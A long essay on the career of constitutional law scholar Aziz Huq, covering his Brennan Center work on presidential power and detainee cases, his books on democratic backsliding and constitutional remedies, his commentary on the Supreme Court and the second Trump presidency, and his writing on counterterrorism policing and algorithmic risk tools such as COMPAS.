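# Aziz Huq: the career of a constitutional lawyer who came to write about AI in government

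## Who is Aziz Huq, and what did he do before he became a professor?

Aziz Z. Huq is an American legal scholar and the Frank and Bernice J. Greenberg Professor of Law at the University of Chicago, where he has taught since 2009. He works on the constitutional law of the United States and other countries. He is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, which says his topics range from democratic backsliding to the regulation of AI. In democratic backsliding, an elected government gradually weakens elections, rights and checks on its power, often through formally legal steps. Huq also holds an appointment in sociology, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Aziz Z. Huq* page, and sits on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois.

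Most of this work turns on one question: what may the state do to a person, and who can stop it?

A few terms come up throughout. Constitutional law sets up a government's institutions and limits what they may do. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures before the state takes away life, liberty or property. Equal protection is the constitutional rule against unjustified unequal treatment by the state. American courts mostly apply it to intentional discrimination. A constitutional remedy is what a court can order, such as release, damages or an injunction, when the state has violated someone's constitutional rights. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule for prediction or classification from past data instead of following one a programmer wrote. Huq began writing about machine learning only after he became a professor.

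### Education, clerkships and the International Crisis Group

Huq studied French and international studies at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he graduated in 1996. He finished law school at Columbia in 2001. Columbia gave him the John Ordronaux Prize, which goes to the student who graduates first in the class.

He then clerked for Judge Robert D. Sack of the federal appeals court in New York in 2001–02 and for Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg of the Supreme Court from October 2003, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Huq, Aziz Z*. The Supreme Court's term begins in October, so the second clerkship was in the 2003–04 term. A law clerk is usually a recent graduate who spends a year working for a judge, reading the parties' briefs, researching the law and helping to draft opinions. Supreme Court clerks also sift through the thousands of petitions from people who want the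 Court to take their case.

Between the two, he went abroad. In 2002 a human rights fellowship from Columbia took him to the International Crisis Group, an organisation that researches armed conflicts and advises governments on how to prevent or end them. He worked on constitutional reform in Afghanistan, where the Taliban government had fallen a few months before and a new constitution had not yet been adopted. He went on to do similar work for Crisis Group, as a senior consultant analyst, on Pakistan, then ruled by a general, and on Nepal and Sri Lanka, which were fighting civil wars for much of the decade. The American Law Institute describes the subject of this work as constitutional design and implementation, which covers both how a constitution divides power and whether people obey it.

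### The Brennan Center and the argument about presidential power

Around 2004 Huq joined the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University School of Law. The center's *Democracy & Justice* (2008) describes it as "part think tank, part public interest law firm, part advocacy group". He started as associate counsel and became director of its Liberty and National Security Project. The project dealt with what the George W. Bush administration had done since the attacks of September 11, 2001: imprisonment without trial at Guantánamo Bay, wiretapping without warrants, coercive interrogation, and the transfer of suspects to countries that torture.

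His first book, *Unchecked and Unbalanced: Presidential Power in a Time of Terror* (2007), came out of that work. He wrote it with Frederick A. O. Schwarz Jr., who had been chief counsel to the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed decades of illegal spying by the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book starts with the abuses of the Cold War, then describes the undoing of the 1970s reforms after September 11, and finally examines whether the new policies are constitutional.

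In an excerpt published in the *Washington Post* in April 2007, Schwarz and Huq said that Bush was the first president to claim that the Constitution allowed him to set statutes aside permanently whenever he judged that national security required it. Under that theory, laws against torture and warrantless surveillance would bind a president only as long as he agreed to them. Schwarz and Huq traced the theory to 1987 and the Iran-contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and illegally financed rebels in Nicaragua. Eight Republicans on the investigating committee, led by Dick Cheney, then a congressman, signed a minority report in which they wrote approvingly of "monarchical notions of prerogative". In December 2005 Cheney, by then vice president, referred reporters to that report for his views.

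The authors contrast this with the founding period. Alexander Hamilton, the strongest advocate of a vigorous presidency, rejected comparisons between the new office and the English crown. The crown had lost the power to suspend Parliament's laws after the revolution of 1688, about a century before the Constitutional Convention met. A president who could annul statutes would therefore hold a power that the British king did not have in 1787.

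Huq's comparison of Bush with earlier American presidents is shakier. At a 2007 launch event held by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he contrasted Bush with Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus (the right of a prisoner to make the government justify the detention before a judge) during the Civil War. Huq said that Bush acted in secret, in an emergency with no identifiable end, and insisted that his actions were lawful, whereas earlier presidents had conceded that they were overreaching. But Lincoln told Congress in July 1861 that he believed he had violated no law. Secrecy doesn't clearly distinguish Bush from his predecessors either, since the abuses that the Church Committee uncovered had been secret for decades. The contrast in the *Washington Post* piece is sounder. Lincoln went to Congress afterwards and got its approval, while the Bush administration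 denied that Congress had any say.

Cheney's side answered that a dangerous world requires a president who can act fast and in secret. Huq's reply, in the paper *Twelve Steps to Restore Checks and Balances*, was mostly practical. He argued that when a president decides alone, no one has a forum to point out a policy's flaws, so mistakes last longer, and the resulting scandals lose the country allies and give its enemies propaganda. Schwarz told the Senate Judiciary Committee much the same in 2009, and said that the harm outweighed whatever useful intelligence the methods had produced in particular cases. Because so much of the record was classified, outsiders had no good way to confirm or refute that judgment.

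Reviewers liked the book with reservations. Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times* found little new reporting in it but called it necessary reading, and Publishers Weekly complained that it didn't offer "much of a plan". *Twelve Steps* partly supplies one. Among other things, it called on the government to publish the secret legal opinions behind its interrogation and surveillance policies, and on Congress to restore habeas corpus and limit executive privilege (a president's claimed right to withhold documents from Congress). It also called on presidential candidates not to get around the law with signing statements, which are comments a president attaches to a bill when signing it. By Huq's figures, Bush had used them to challenge more than 1,100 statutory provisions by 2007, compared with about 600 for all earlier presidents combined.

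Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired army officer, shared the authors' alarm but thought that complaints like theirs addressed a symptom rather than the cause. In *The Semiwarriors*, a review of several books on the presidency for The Nation, he blamed "semiwar", a term used by James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, for permanent partial mobilisation against a permanent crisis. Under it, a small circle of unelected experts makes security policy, the public stays out of it, and Congress gives way. Bacevich argued that replacing Bush would change little, because the Democrats wanted to capture the powerful presidency and had no plan to shrink it. He thought only a rethinking of American foreign policy could shrink the presidency, and he did not expect one.

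Schwarz and Huq had already granted part of this. They wrote that Congress sank back into "Cold War apathy" soon after the 1970s reforms, and they criticised Bill Clinton for ignoring a House vote against intervention in Kosovo and for governing by presidential directive. But they also argued that the legal claim does damage of its own. Semiwar dates from the 1940s, yet on their account no president before Bush had asserted a standing power to override statutes, so semiwar does not fully explain that assertion. A successor can also renounce a legal claim, which is why *Twelve Steps* begins by asking every candidate in the 2008 election to do so. Bacevich's pessimism about whether a successor would want to is harder to answer. Even Robert Philbin, who reviewed the book warmly for the magazine *Nth Position*, doubted that a new president would hand back powers that the last one had collected.

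### The dispute over the New York police report

The project also challenged local police. In August 2007 the New York Police Department published *Radicalization in the West*, a 90-page study by two of its analysts, Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt. They examined eleven terrorism cases, all involving Muslims, and described four stages by which an ordinary person becomes a terrorist. The signs that someone had entered the process included growing a beard, giving up cigarettes and alcohol, and becoming active in community issues. They accepted that no useful profile of a terrorist existed, but offered the stages as a tool for prediction and urged the police to find people at the earliest one.

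Huq told the New York magazine City Limits that the study "doesn't follow the rules of inference". The study looked for what people who plotted attacks had in common. To learn whether a trait predicts violence, one must also look at people who have the trait and never hurt anyone. If thousands of New Yorkers grow beards and turn devout for every one who plans a bombing, those changes are almost no help to a detective trying to identify the bomber. Huq still expected the study to influence police tactics, "even if only by osmosis", and to lead to more religious and racial profiling.

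Samuel Rascoff, who had been the department's director of intelligence analysis, defended early surveillance in a speech, speaking for himself. Criminal law applies only after a crime, he said, which is too late for terrorism. He argued that intelligence officers can watch lawful activity without sending anyone to prison for it, and that by preventing an attack they also prevent the crackdown on liberties that would follow. The argument has force, but it depends on a reliable way to tell which lawful behaviour is a warning sign, and Huq said the study had failed to establish one.

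The Brennan Center for Justice advised a coalition of Muslim and Arab community leaders that took these objections to the police commissioner. The department eventually added a clarification to the study without announcing it, but did not withdraw the findings. *Mapping Muslims*, a CUNY School of Law report on police surveillance of the city's Muslims, presents press investigations in 2012 as confirming the coalition's warnings.

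### Two Americans held in Iraq

Huq's most important case reached the Supreme Court in 2008. The case concerned Shawqi Omar and Mohammad Munaf, United States citizens whom American soldiers had seized in Iraq. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Geren v. Omar and Munaf v. Geren* (2008) gives their side. Omar had moved to Iraq to look for construction work, and soldiers arrested him in October 2004. Munaf was interpreting for three Romanian journalists in March 2005 when kidnappers took all four. American officers arrested him soon after the four were released. While his lawyers were filing a habeas petition in Washington, the military brought him before an Iraqi court, which convicted him of helping to organise the kidnapping and sentenced him to death.

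The government argued that American judges could not hear either man's case because the Multinational Force in Iraq, a coalition of 26 countries, was holding them. The Brennan Center called this the "blue helmet" exception, after the headgear of United Nations peacekeepers. But the soldiers holding the two men were Americans under American command. If the courts accepted the argument, the government could detain its own citizens without judicial review by acting through a coalition.

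The lower courts split. In Omar's case, a district judge barred the military from handing him over to Iraq, and the appeals court upheld the order. In Munaf's case, another judge of the same district court dismissed the petition. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Munaf v. Geren* (2008) explains that the judge relied partly on an earlier Supreme Court decision that had turned away Japanese prisoners after the Second World War. The Supreme Court took both cases together. The list of counsel in its *Munaf v. Geren* (2008) names Huq first among the prisoners' lawyers, although Joseph Margulies of the MacArthur Justice Center argued the case.

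All nine justices agreed on the result. As SCOTUSblog summarises the judgment, federal courts can hear a habeas petition from an American citizen in this position, even if the force is labelled multinational. But they may not use that power to stop the military from transferring a person held in a foreign country, and accused of crimes there, to that country for prosecution. The justices said the lower courts should have dismissed both petitions promptly. Justice David Souter wrote a concurrence, which Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer joined, leaving open whether the same rule would apply to a citizen who faces a well-documented probability of torture.

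So Huq's clients won the right to a hearing but got none of the relief they wanted from it. Huq later wrote a book about the gap between rights and remedies. The Brennan Center petitioned unsuccessfully for a rehearing that July. Omar tried again, arguing that Iraqi jailers would torture him. In 2011, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against him. It read the 2008 decision as settling that the executive had legal authority to transfer him.

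A similar problem arose in *Kiyemba v. Obama*. The case concerned Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority from western China, whom the government still held at Guantánamo although it no longer claimed they were enemy combatants. The appeals court had ruled that a judge could not order their release into the United States. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Amicus Brief* (2009), a friend-of-the-court filing supporting the prisoners, lists Huq among the Brennan Center's lawyers. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then sent it back in March 2010 without deciding the question, because other countries had since offered to take the men. By then Huq was teaching in Chicago.

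## What does Huq argue about courts and the decline of democracy?

At the Brennan Center, Huq asked judges to restrain the executive. In the books he has written since moving to Chicago in 2009, he asks why judges so often fail to do so, and how a democracy can decline while its courts stay open and its elections go ahead. According to the American Constitution Society, he won an early prize after the move for a paper on criminal law, and he is now the Mark Claster Mamolen Teaching Scholar as well as holding the Greenberg professorship. The graduating students gave him their teaching award in 2015, according to the American Law Institute.

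### How elected governments weaken democracy

Huq wrote *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy* (2018) with Tom Ginsburg, a Chicago colleague who studies constitutions around the world. It grew out of their article *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), in which they asked whether the United States was at risk of democratic backsliding and whether its Constitution would prevent it. Donald Trump's election prompted the book, but most of it is about other countries and longer-term causes. The book won the International Society of Public Law's 2019 book prize.

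Ginsburg and Huq call a country a liberal constitutional democracy if it has freedom of speech and association, competitive elections whose losers give up power, and enough rule of law that officials treat the government's friends and opponents alike. Elections alone are not enough, because a government that jails its critics or audits only its opponents' taxes can hold regular elections and never lose. The three elements support each other, since a party gives up power more readily if it expects to be free to speak, organise and run again.

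No country meets this standard perfectly, and Ginsburg and Huq concede that how much decay is too much is a matter of judgment. Their test case is Wisconsin in 2016, which had a strict voter identification law and an extreme partisan gerrymander, with electoral districts that politicians had drawn to favour one party. They still count its elections as democratic because voters could change who held power through primaries, local contests and statewide ballots.

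A democracy can end quickly, which Ginsburg and Huq call authoritarian collapse, or slowly, which they call democratic erosion. They argue that erosion is now the greater danger. Germany's democracy collapsed quickly. Hitler used the Reichstag fire of February 1933 to obtain an emergency decree suspending basic freedoms, and within a month parliament had given him the power to rule without its consent. In the American South after the 1870s, democracy eroded over decades as white Democrats took the vote from Black citizens through fraud, violence, poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries. The number of Black legislators in Mississippi fell from 64 in 1873 to none in 1895.

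They support this with counts from existing indexes. Between 1972 and 2016, Freedom House, an organisation that grades countries' political freedom, moved countries from free to partly free 56 times, and from free directly to unfree only 7 times. In the Polity index, which goes back to 1800, they count 90 erosions and 39 collapses. But 90 is probably too high, because they define erosion as substantial decay yet count even a small fall in a democracy's Polity score.

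Ginsburg and Huq attribute the trend to gradual erosion being harder to resist than a coup. Everyone can see that democracy is under attack when soldiers occupy parliament, but when a government changes a dozen laws over several years, each with some plausible justification, its opponents can't easily agree on which one is worth fighting. Ginsburg and Huq identify five ways a government can gradually erode democracy: amending the constitution, removing the checks that branches of government have on each other, bringing the civil service under political control, narrowing public debate, and making it harder for the opposition to win elections.

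Hungary's government used all five. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution. Since 1995 any change to the rules for amendment had required four-fifths of parliament, but a two-thirds vote could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz repealed it. In April 2011 the party passed a new constitution without a referendum. Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled the new seats, gave an office under its control a say in which judges heard which cases, and put loyalists on the bodies that oversaw elections and the media. A new law on billboards drove the second-largest billboard manufacturer out of business and left a company linked to Fidesz dominant. In 2014 the party's vote fell to 44.5%, but it still won two-thirds of the seats.

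The cleverest device was a budget council. The new constitution let the council veto any budget that added to the national debt, a power that looked like a debt rule when read on its own. It also let the president dissolve a parliament that had not passed a budget by 31 March. If the opposition won an election, Fidesz's appointees on the council could block its budget, and a Fidesz president could then dissolve the parliament.

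Ginsburg and Huq consider a sudden collapse of democracy in the United States very unlikely. The rival branches of its armed forces would find it hard to organise a coup together. Presidents also have little reason to suspend the Constitution in an emergency, because Congress and the courts already let them do so much, with serious harm to the people they detain or watch. They think gradual erosion is far more likely, and that the Constitution and the Supreme Court's interpretation of it make erosion easier. The Constitution dates from 1787 and is very hard to amend, so it contains few of the lessons later drafters learned from failed democracies.

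To illustrate the danger, they invent a president who owns a media company. She purges the civil service on the theory that a president may control the entire executive branch. Tax officials audit her company's competitors, and prosecutors pursue former officeholders over trivial mistakes. She ends up with a third term. The authors based each step on a real event in a backsliding country, although they did not expect the whole sequence to happen.

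Some American conservatives would answer that Franklin Roosevelt did much of this in the 1930s. He greatly expanded the executive, tried to add justices to the Supreme Court, and broke the custom that presidents serve only two terms. Ginsburg and Huq reply that elections stayed competitive, protection for speech grew, and Congress defeated the plan for the Court. Their reply depends on their definition, which sets no limit on the size of government, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks a large administrative state itself threatens self-government.

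Huq and Ginsburg propose repairs that include nonpartisan bodies to run elections, stronger legal protection for civil servants, and independent officers who look for fraud and abuse of power. They also discuss emergency powers that expire unless legislators renew them by increasingly large majorities. None of this helps much once a party that wants to erode democracy holds office. By then, they argue, its opponents have to beat it at the polls. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) made the same point to American voters in an online essay that accompanied the book, and treated it as obvious.

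Roberto Gargarella, an Argentine constitutional theorist, thought Ginsburg and Huq's book was the most complete work on its subject but objected to its foundations. In *Review of Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq*, Gargarella (2019) argued that the book reduces democracy to voting. He thought citizens feel alienated because eighteenth-century constitutions give them few chances to take part in decisions, and that better checks on presidents would not change that. He also criticized the book for treating erosion as new, when Latin American presidents have been taking power from the other branches since the 1850s.

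The complaint about novelty is only partly fair, given how much Ginsburg and Huq make of the American South. They also say that elections alone do not make a democracy. But Gargarella has a point about participation, because their definition includes no measure of whether citizens have any influence between elections. Ginsburg and Huq write that commitment to democracy is a matter of beliefs, which people pick up from families, schools and churches. If Gargarella is right that people lose this commitment because institutions shut them out, then the loss is partly a problem of constitutional design, which is Ginsburg and Huq's own subject.

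### Why courts leave violations without a remedy

In *The Collapse of Constitutional Remedies* (2021), Huq argues that most people who take the police or other officials to federal court for violating the Constitution get no relief, like his clients in the Iraq case. According to the University of Chicago's *In new book, legal scholar examines how courts have failed to protect*, he had long thought of the federal courts as independent protectors of rights but came to doubt this while teaching a course on them. He wrote much of the book in the summer of 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

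One of Huq's examples is Alexander Baxter, a homeless man whom police suspected of attempted burglary. Officers released a dog on him while, by his account, he was raising his hands in surrender, and the bites put him in hospital. He sued but lost because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, judges look for an earlier decision on closely similar facts. If they find none, they can dismiss the claim without deciding whether the official broke the law, which leaves the next victim without a precedent too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baxter's appeal in 2020.

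The justices developed qualified immunity over about twenty years, partly through lawsuits with much lower stakes. In one, high school students contested their expulsion for spiking the punch at a school event. Huq lists other rules with similar effects. Judges seldom let people sue federal officers for damages unless a statute authorises it, and they have become more willing to admit evidence that the police obtained illegally. As the review *The Most Endangered Branch* (2022) points out, he also criticises some limits on the rights themselves, such as the rule that an officer needs only "reasonable suspicion" of a crime to stop and frisk someone.

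Huq argues that businesses that object to regulation do better in court. In the same year that it turned Baxter away, the Supreme Court ruled for Seila Law, a small California firm facing proceedings by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The firm complained that the president could not freely dismiss the bureau's director. There was no evidence that the president had tried to dismiss him, so it is hard to see how the restriction had harmed the firm. Huq contrasts this with the earlier case of Adolph Lyons, who asked for an order to stop the Los Angeles police from using chokeholds. The Supreme Court refused the order, and Lyons ended up with nominal damages.

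Huq traces the difference to Article III of the Constitution, which created the federal judiciary. In *Partisanship, Remedies, and the Rule of Law* (2022), a reply to critics, he explains that Article III protects individual judges by making them hard to remove, but leaves their selection to the president and the Senate. The framers assumed that few lawyers would be qualified for the bench and that the Senate would stand above party politics. Both assumptions failed within a few decades, and politicians could then choose judges who shared their views. Justices appointed by liberal presidents widened remedies in the mid-twentieth century. Richard Nixon campaigned against their rulings, and the justices he appointed began to narrow remedies again.

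Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because liberal justices supported some of the barriers too. Huq adds that judges rely on the police and the rest of the state to enforce their orders, and risk their own standing when they rule against the state.

Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, and his law clerk Aaron Gordon reviewed the book in *Rights, Structure, and Remediation*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*. They share some of Huq's dislike of qualified immunity but reject his account of its cause. They ask how weak judicial independence could have produced the collapse when Congress has not abolished or packed courts in the relevant period. They also deny that there is a double standard, pointing out that Lyons could sue for damages while Seila Law was defending itself against the government. They think Huq's proposal that Congress take some constitutional claims away from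 the federal courts would endanger the rule of law.

Huq's answer on causation is convincing. He never claimed that Congress pressures sitting judges. A judge nobody can remove may still hold the views a president picked her for, and political scientists have found for decades that those views help predict how justices vote. He is also right about Lyons. Damages for one chokehold do not prevent another, and qualified immunity often keeps victims from getting damages at all.

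The statistical dispute is less conclusive. Willett and Gordon compared Supreme Court rulings on federal statutes and found no significant difference between kinds of constitutional claim. Huq replied that their count seems to leave out challenges to police violence, and that a single ruling can keep thousands of people from bringing claims in court. He offered the Court's 2021–22 term as new evidence. That term, the justices limited the government's power to regulate greenhouse gases, although no such regulation was in force, and barred suits over police failures to give suspects the *Miranda* warnings. But because Huq picked these cases himself, they illustrate his argument more than they test it.

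This dispute rests on a disagreement about which rights matter most. Huq thinks it obvious that an illegal beating is worse than a rule that may lead to a fine. Willett and Gordon answer that he has no principled way to rank the Constitution's protections. After Huq replied, Gordon defended the review again in *A Reaffirmation of Rights, Structure, and Remediation*.

The two sides also mean different things by the rule of law, the subject of Huq's next book, *The Rule of Law: A Very Short Introduction* (2024). In their earlier work, Ginsburg and Huq used the term narrowly, following the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, for whom the rule of law is about procedure and does not guarantee just laws. They set aside the economist Friedrich Hayek's libertarian version, which includes strong property rights and a small state. Even the narrow version requires more than good judicial opinions.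 In the remedies book, Huq complains that courts keep announcing rights while removing the means to enforce them.

### The Supreme Court and the second Trump presidency

Since 2025 Huq has applied these arguments to current events, often in the *London Review of Books*. In an October 2025 essay there, he describes how Texas Republicans, who already held 25 of the state's 38 congressional seats, redrew its districts at Trump's request to gain five more. In April 2026 he wrote about two policies for making citizens deportable. He expected the courts to stop the better-known one, which narrowed birthright citizenship. He was more worried about the removal of citizenship from naturalised Americans, because judges were unlikely to review it. This concern follows the reasoning of his book on remedies, which focuses on policies that nobody can challenge effectively in court.

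Huq went further in Gultasli's July 2026 interview with him for the European Center for Populism Studies, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*. He considered the Court's 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution the most important decision. The ruling formally covers only the president, but Huq said that it had also encouraged officials and agents to behave as though the law no longer applied to them, and that the justices arguably bore moral responsibility for the deaths that followed. He mentioned Alex Pretti, whom immigration agents had shot dead in Minneapolis.

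It is hard to show that a ruling about presidents changed how armed agents behave in the street. Huq's own book offers a more direct explanation, which is that federal officers had little to fear from lawsuits well before 2024.

His other main example was *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court had decided the week before. The justices accepted the unitary executive theory, under which the president may dismiss almost any official in the executive branch. Its defenders say that an elected president should control the people who exercise executive power. Huq finds this reading of the Constitution unpersuasive, and he fears its effect on prosecutors. He said that prosecutors whom the president can fire had come under immense pressure to charge Trump's opponents, including James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. That pressure began before the ruling,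 but the ruling makes it harder to resist. *Slaughter* also extends the principle on which Seila Law won in 2020. The imaginary president of 2018 had used the same theory to purge her civil service.

Huq also blamed the Court for weakening the limits on gerrymandering. After Texas redrew its map, other Republican states did the same, Democratic states responded, and few competitive districts remained.

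On one point, Huq is now more hopeful about the Constitution than he and Ginsburg were in 2018. States and localities run American elections, so a president can't take over elections as easily as a government in Hungary or Poland could. He also made this point in the London Review of Books in October 2026, shortly before the midterms, after driving between Wisconsin towns where the voting rules changed every few miles.

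The second edition of *How to Save a Constitutional Democracy*, which Huq wrote with Ginsburg, appeared in 2026 with an afterword from March of that year. The University of Chicago Press lists among its new questions why autocrats tend to be more dangerous when they return to power. Huq suggested one reason in the Gultasli interview, borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to stay for a long time takes a little each year and lets the economy grow, while one who expects to leave soon takes all he can. Huq thinks Trump has moved towards the second approach, and cited reports that Trump's assets grew by about $2 billion between 2024 and the end of 2025. The idea fits Trump better than it fits his party, which is still redrawing districts to hold power for years.

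When Gultasli asked which reforms he would put first, Huq said he had no complete answer. He wanted stronger checks on the executive, including independent prosecutors and auditors, and a more proportional system for electing Congress. He also thought the traditional parties had collapsed and people hurt by economic change needed new organisations to represent them. This is closer to what Gargarella asked for in 2019, although Huq still looks mainly to elected representatives, whereas Gargarella wanted citizens to take part in decisions themselves.

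## How did Huq come to write about algorithms in government?

In 2007 Huq criticised the New York police for trying to predict terrorism from signs such as beards. Ten years later he published a paper with computer scientists on software that predicts crime. His publications in between suggest how he got from the first subject to the second, although this is an inference from their order and content rather than his own explanation.

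### Surveys of Muslims in New York and London

Huq's path to writing about algorithms began with a study of what makes Muslim Americans willing to help the police against terrorism. He worked on it with Tom Tyler, a psychologist, and Stephen Schulhofer, a law professor, both then at New York University. The team held trial interviews with 100 people in 2008, before Huq left the Brennan Center.

Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, compared two explanations of why people cooperate with the police. On the instrumental view, people cooperate when they expect to gain from it, for instance because they fear an attack and think the police can stop one. On the normative view, they cooperate when they regard the police as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. On this view, people judge legitimacy largely by procedural justice,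 which means that officers listen before they decide, apply rules neutrally and treat people with respect.

A survey firm telephoned a random sample of 300 Muslims in New York City between March and June 2009, in English, Bengali, Urdu or Arabic. The response rate was 47%. Respondents rated the police, described their religious and political views, and said whether they would work with officers or report a possible threat, such as someone visiting radical websites.

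The answers supported the normative view. Taken alone, perceptions of fair procedure accounted for 23% of the variation in how legitimate people thought the police were, 10% in general willingness to cooperate, and 9% in willingness to report a threat. Religiosity had no significant effect, and neither did beliefs about how serious the threat was or how well the police were dealing with it. People who believed that American society discriminates against Muslims were less willing to help. How strongly a person identified as American had more influence than perceived fairness on willingness to report a threat.

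Huq and his co-authors also found that people who considered terrorism a serious problem were more tolerant of searches and surveillance, but not of harassment.

For *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (2011), Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer interviewed 300 Muslims in London in early 2010. Fair procedure again predicted cooperation better than police effectiveness or the level of threat did. But they found no correlation between cooperation and legitimacy, so the middle step of the theory did not hold there. A third paper, *How do the purpose and target of policing affect public cooperation?* (Huq, Schulhofer and Tyler, 2011), extended the work to ordinary crime and other minority communities.

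These surveys measured what people said they would do, and a Muslim New Yorker has good reason to sound cooperative when a stranger calls to ask about terrorism. They also can't show whether fair treatment leads people to trust the police or people who already trust the police are quicker to call them fair. Still, the surveys led Huq to look beyond the person the police stopped, who is the focus of a lawsuit, and consider whether everyone else in the neighbourhood would still call the police afterwards.

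Huq published an article on stop-and-frisk in 2017 and one on the meaning of discriminatory intent in 2018. He drew on both when he wrote about algorithms.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Courts across the United States use risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. One of them, COMPAS, uses about 137 questions to rank people from 1 to 10. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did in the two years after they were scored. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, describes the argument that followed. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its scores were calibrated and that a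 given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. In a calibrated system, about 60% of the people with a 60% risk score go on to reoffend.

Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in Group A and 200 in Group B will reoffend. The tool gives everyone a high or a low score, and in both groups 60% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score reoffend. The tool must then give a high score to 800 people in Group A (60% of 800 plus 10% of 200 is 500) and to 200 people in Group B.

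| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 480 | 120 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 320 | 80 |
| Low score, reoffend | 20 | 80 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 180 | 720 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The tool is equally calibrated for both groups, as Northpointe said COMPAS was. But among people who will never reoffend, those in Group A are more than six times as likely to get a high score as those in Group B. ProPublica found a gap of this kind in COMPAS.

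Adjusting the tool does not solve the problem. For a high score to still mean a 60% chance of reoffending, the tool must wrongly flag two people for every three it rightly flags. To bring Group A's error rate down to 10%, it could wrongly flag only 50 people and therefore rightly flag only 75. The other 425 future reoffenders would get low scores. A low score would then mean a 49% chance of reoffending in Group A and a 10% chance in Group B, so the tool would no longer be calibrated. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that this conflict holds generally, except in special cases such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never makes a mistake.

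Huq worked with four computer scientists and statisticians to calculate what would be lost by enforcing equal error rates across races. Their paper, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), treats bail as a problem of costs and benefits. Detaining someone prevents a violent crime with probability *p* and has a cost *c*, measured in crimes prevented. The average gain from detention is therefore *p* − *c*, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose *p* is above *c*, whatever their race. A rule that equalises error rates or detention rates will almost always need a different cutoff for each race.

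They tested this on 3,377 of the Broward County defendants, using their own risk model to choose 30% to detain. A single cutoff would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Equalising those error rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and detaining equal shares of each race would have increased it by 9%.

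Corbett-Davies and colleagues use an example to show that a calibrated tool can still be unfair. An official wants to release every white defendant, but his rule is to detain anyone whose risk is above 30%. If 20% of white defendants reoffend, he can ignore what he knows about each of them and score them all at 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same cutoff to everyone, but he detains no white defendants.

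Two years later, in the *Duke Law Journal*, Huq took up two limits of the study. First, it counts a crime only when the police make an arrest. If officers arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the risk scores and the estimated cost of fairness are both distorted. Second, its measure of benefit leaves out any long-term effect on society. In the article, Huq thanked two of his co-authors for patiently explaining machine learning and statistics to him.

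### Why equal protection law fits algorithms badly

The Duke article covers automated tools that predict crime from large amounts of data to help officials decide whom to stop, detain or imprison. Some predict where crime will happen. Los Angeles police used one called PredPol, which adapted a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. Others predict who will be involved. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, based partly on whether police had arrested them with people who later became homicide victims. Pennsylvania's parole board used machine learning to forecast who would reoffend.

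The evidence on whether these tools work was mixed. In one randomised trial, a tool built on the aftershock method helped patrols cut crime by 7.4%. The Chicago list included fewer than 1% of the people who were later killed and produced no measurable fall in crime.

Huq also explains how a tool trained on police records can reproduce the habits of the police who made them. Researchers who applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland found that it would have sent twice as much policing to Black areas as to white ones, although drug offences were spread fairly evenly across the city. Extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Huq does not think this is inevitable. Sensors that detect gunfire, for example, can reveal shootings in neighbourhoods where residents don't call the police.

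Courts have built equal protection law, which would seem to be the obvious legal answer, around two questions that Huq thinks miss the problem. One is whether an official intended to discriminate. A claimant has to show that the government acted because of race, not just that officials knew a policy would hurt one race more. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected statistical evidence of racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences on this ground.

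A programmer could hide racial hostility in the choice of data, but Huq suspects this is rare, and it would be very hard to prove. More often, a city trains a tool on records of stops and arrests by many officers, some of them prejudiced. Judges have no method for combining those motives. Even if they had one, no precedent settles whether a city takes on its officers' past prejudice by using their records. The city can argue that it used the best data it had, and Huq expects that defence to succeed. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a later review in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites Huq's criticism of the intent test but still applies a modified version of it to risk assessment tools.

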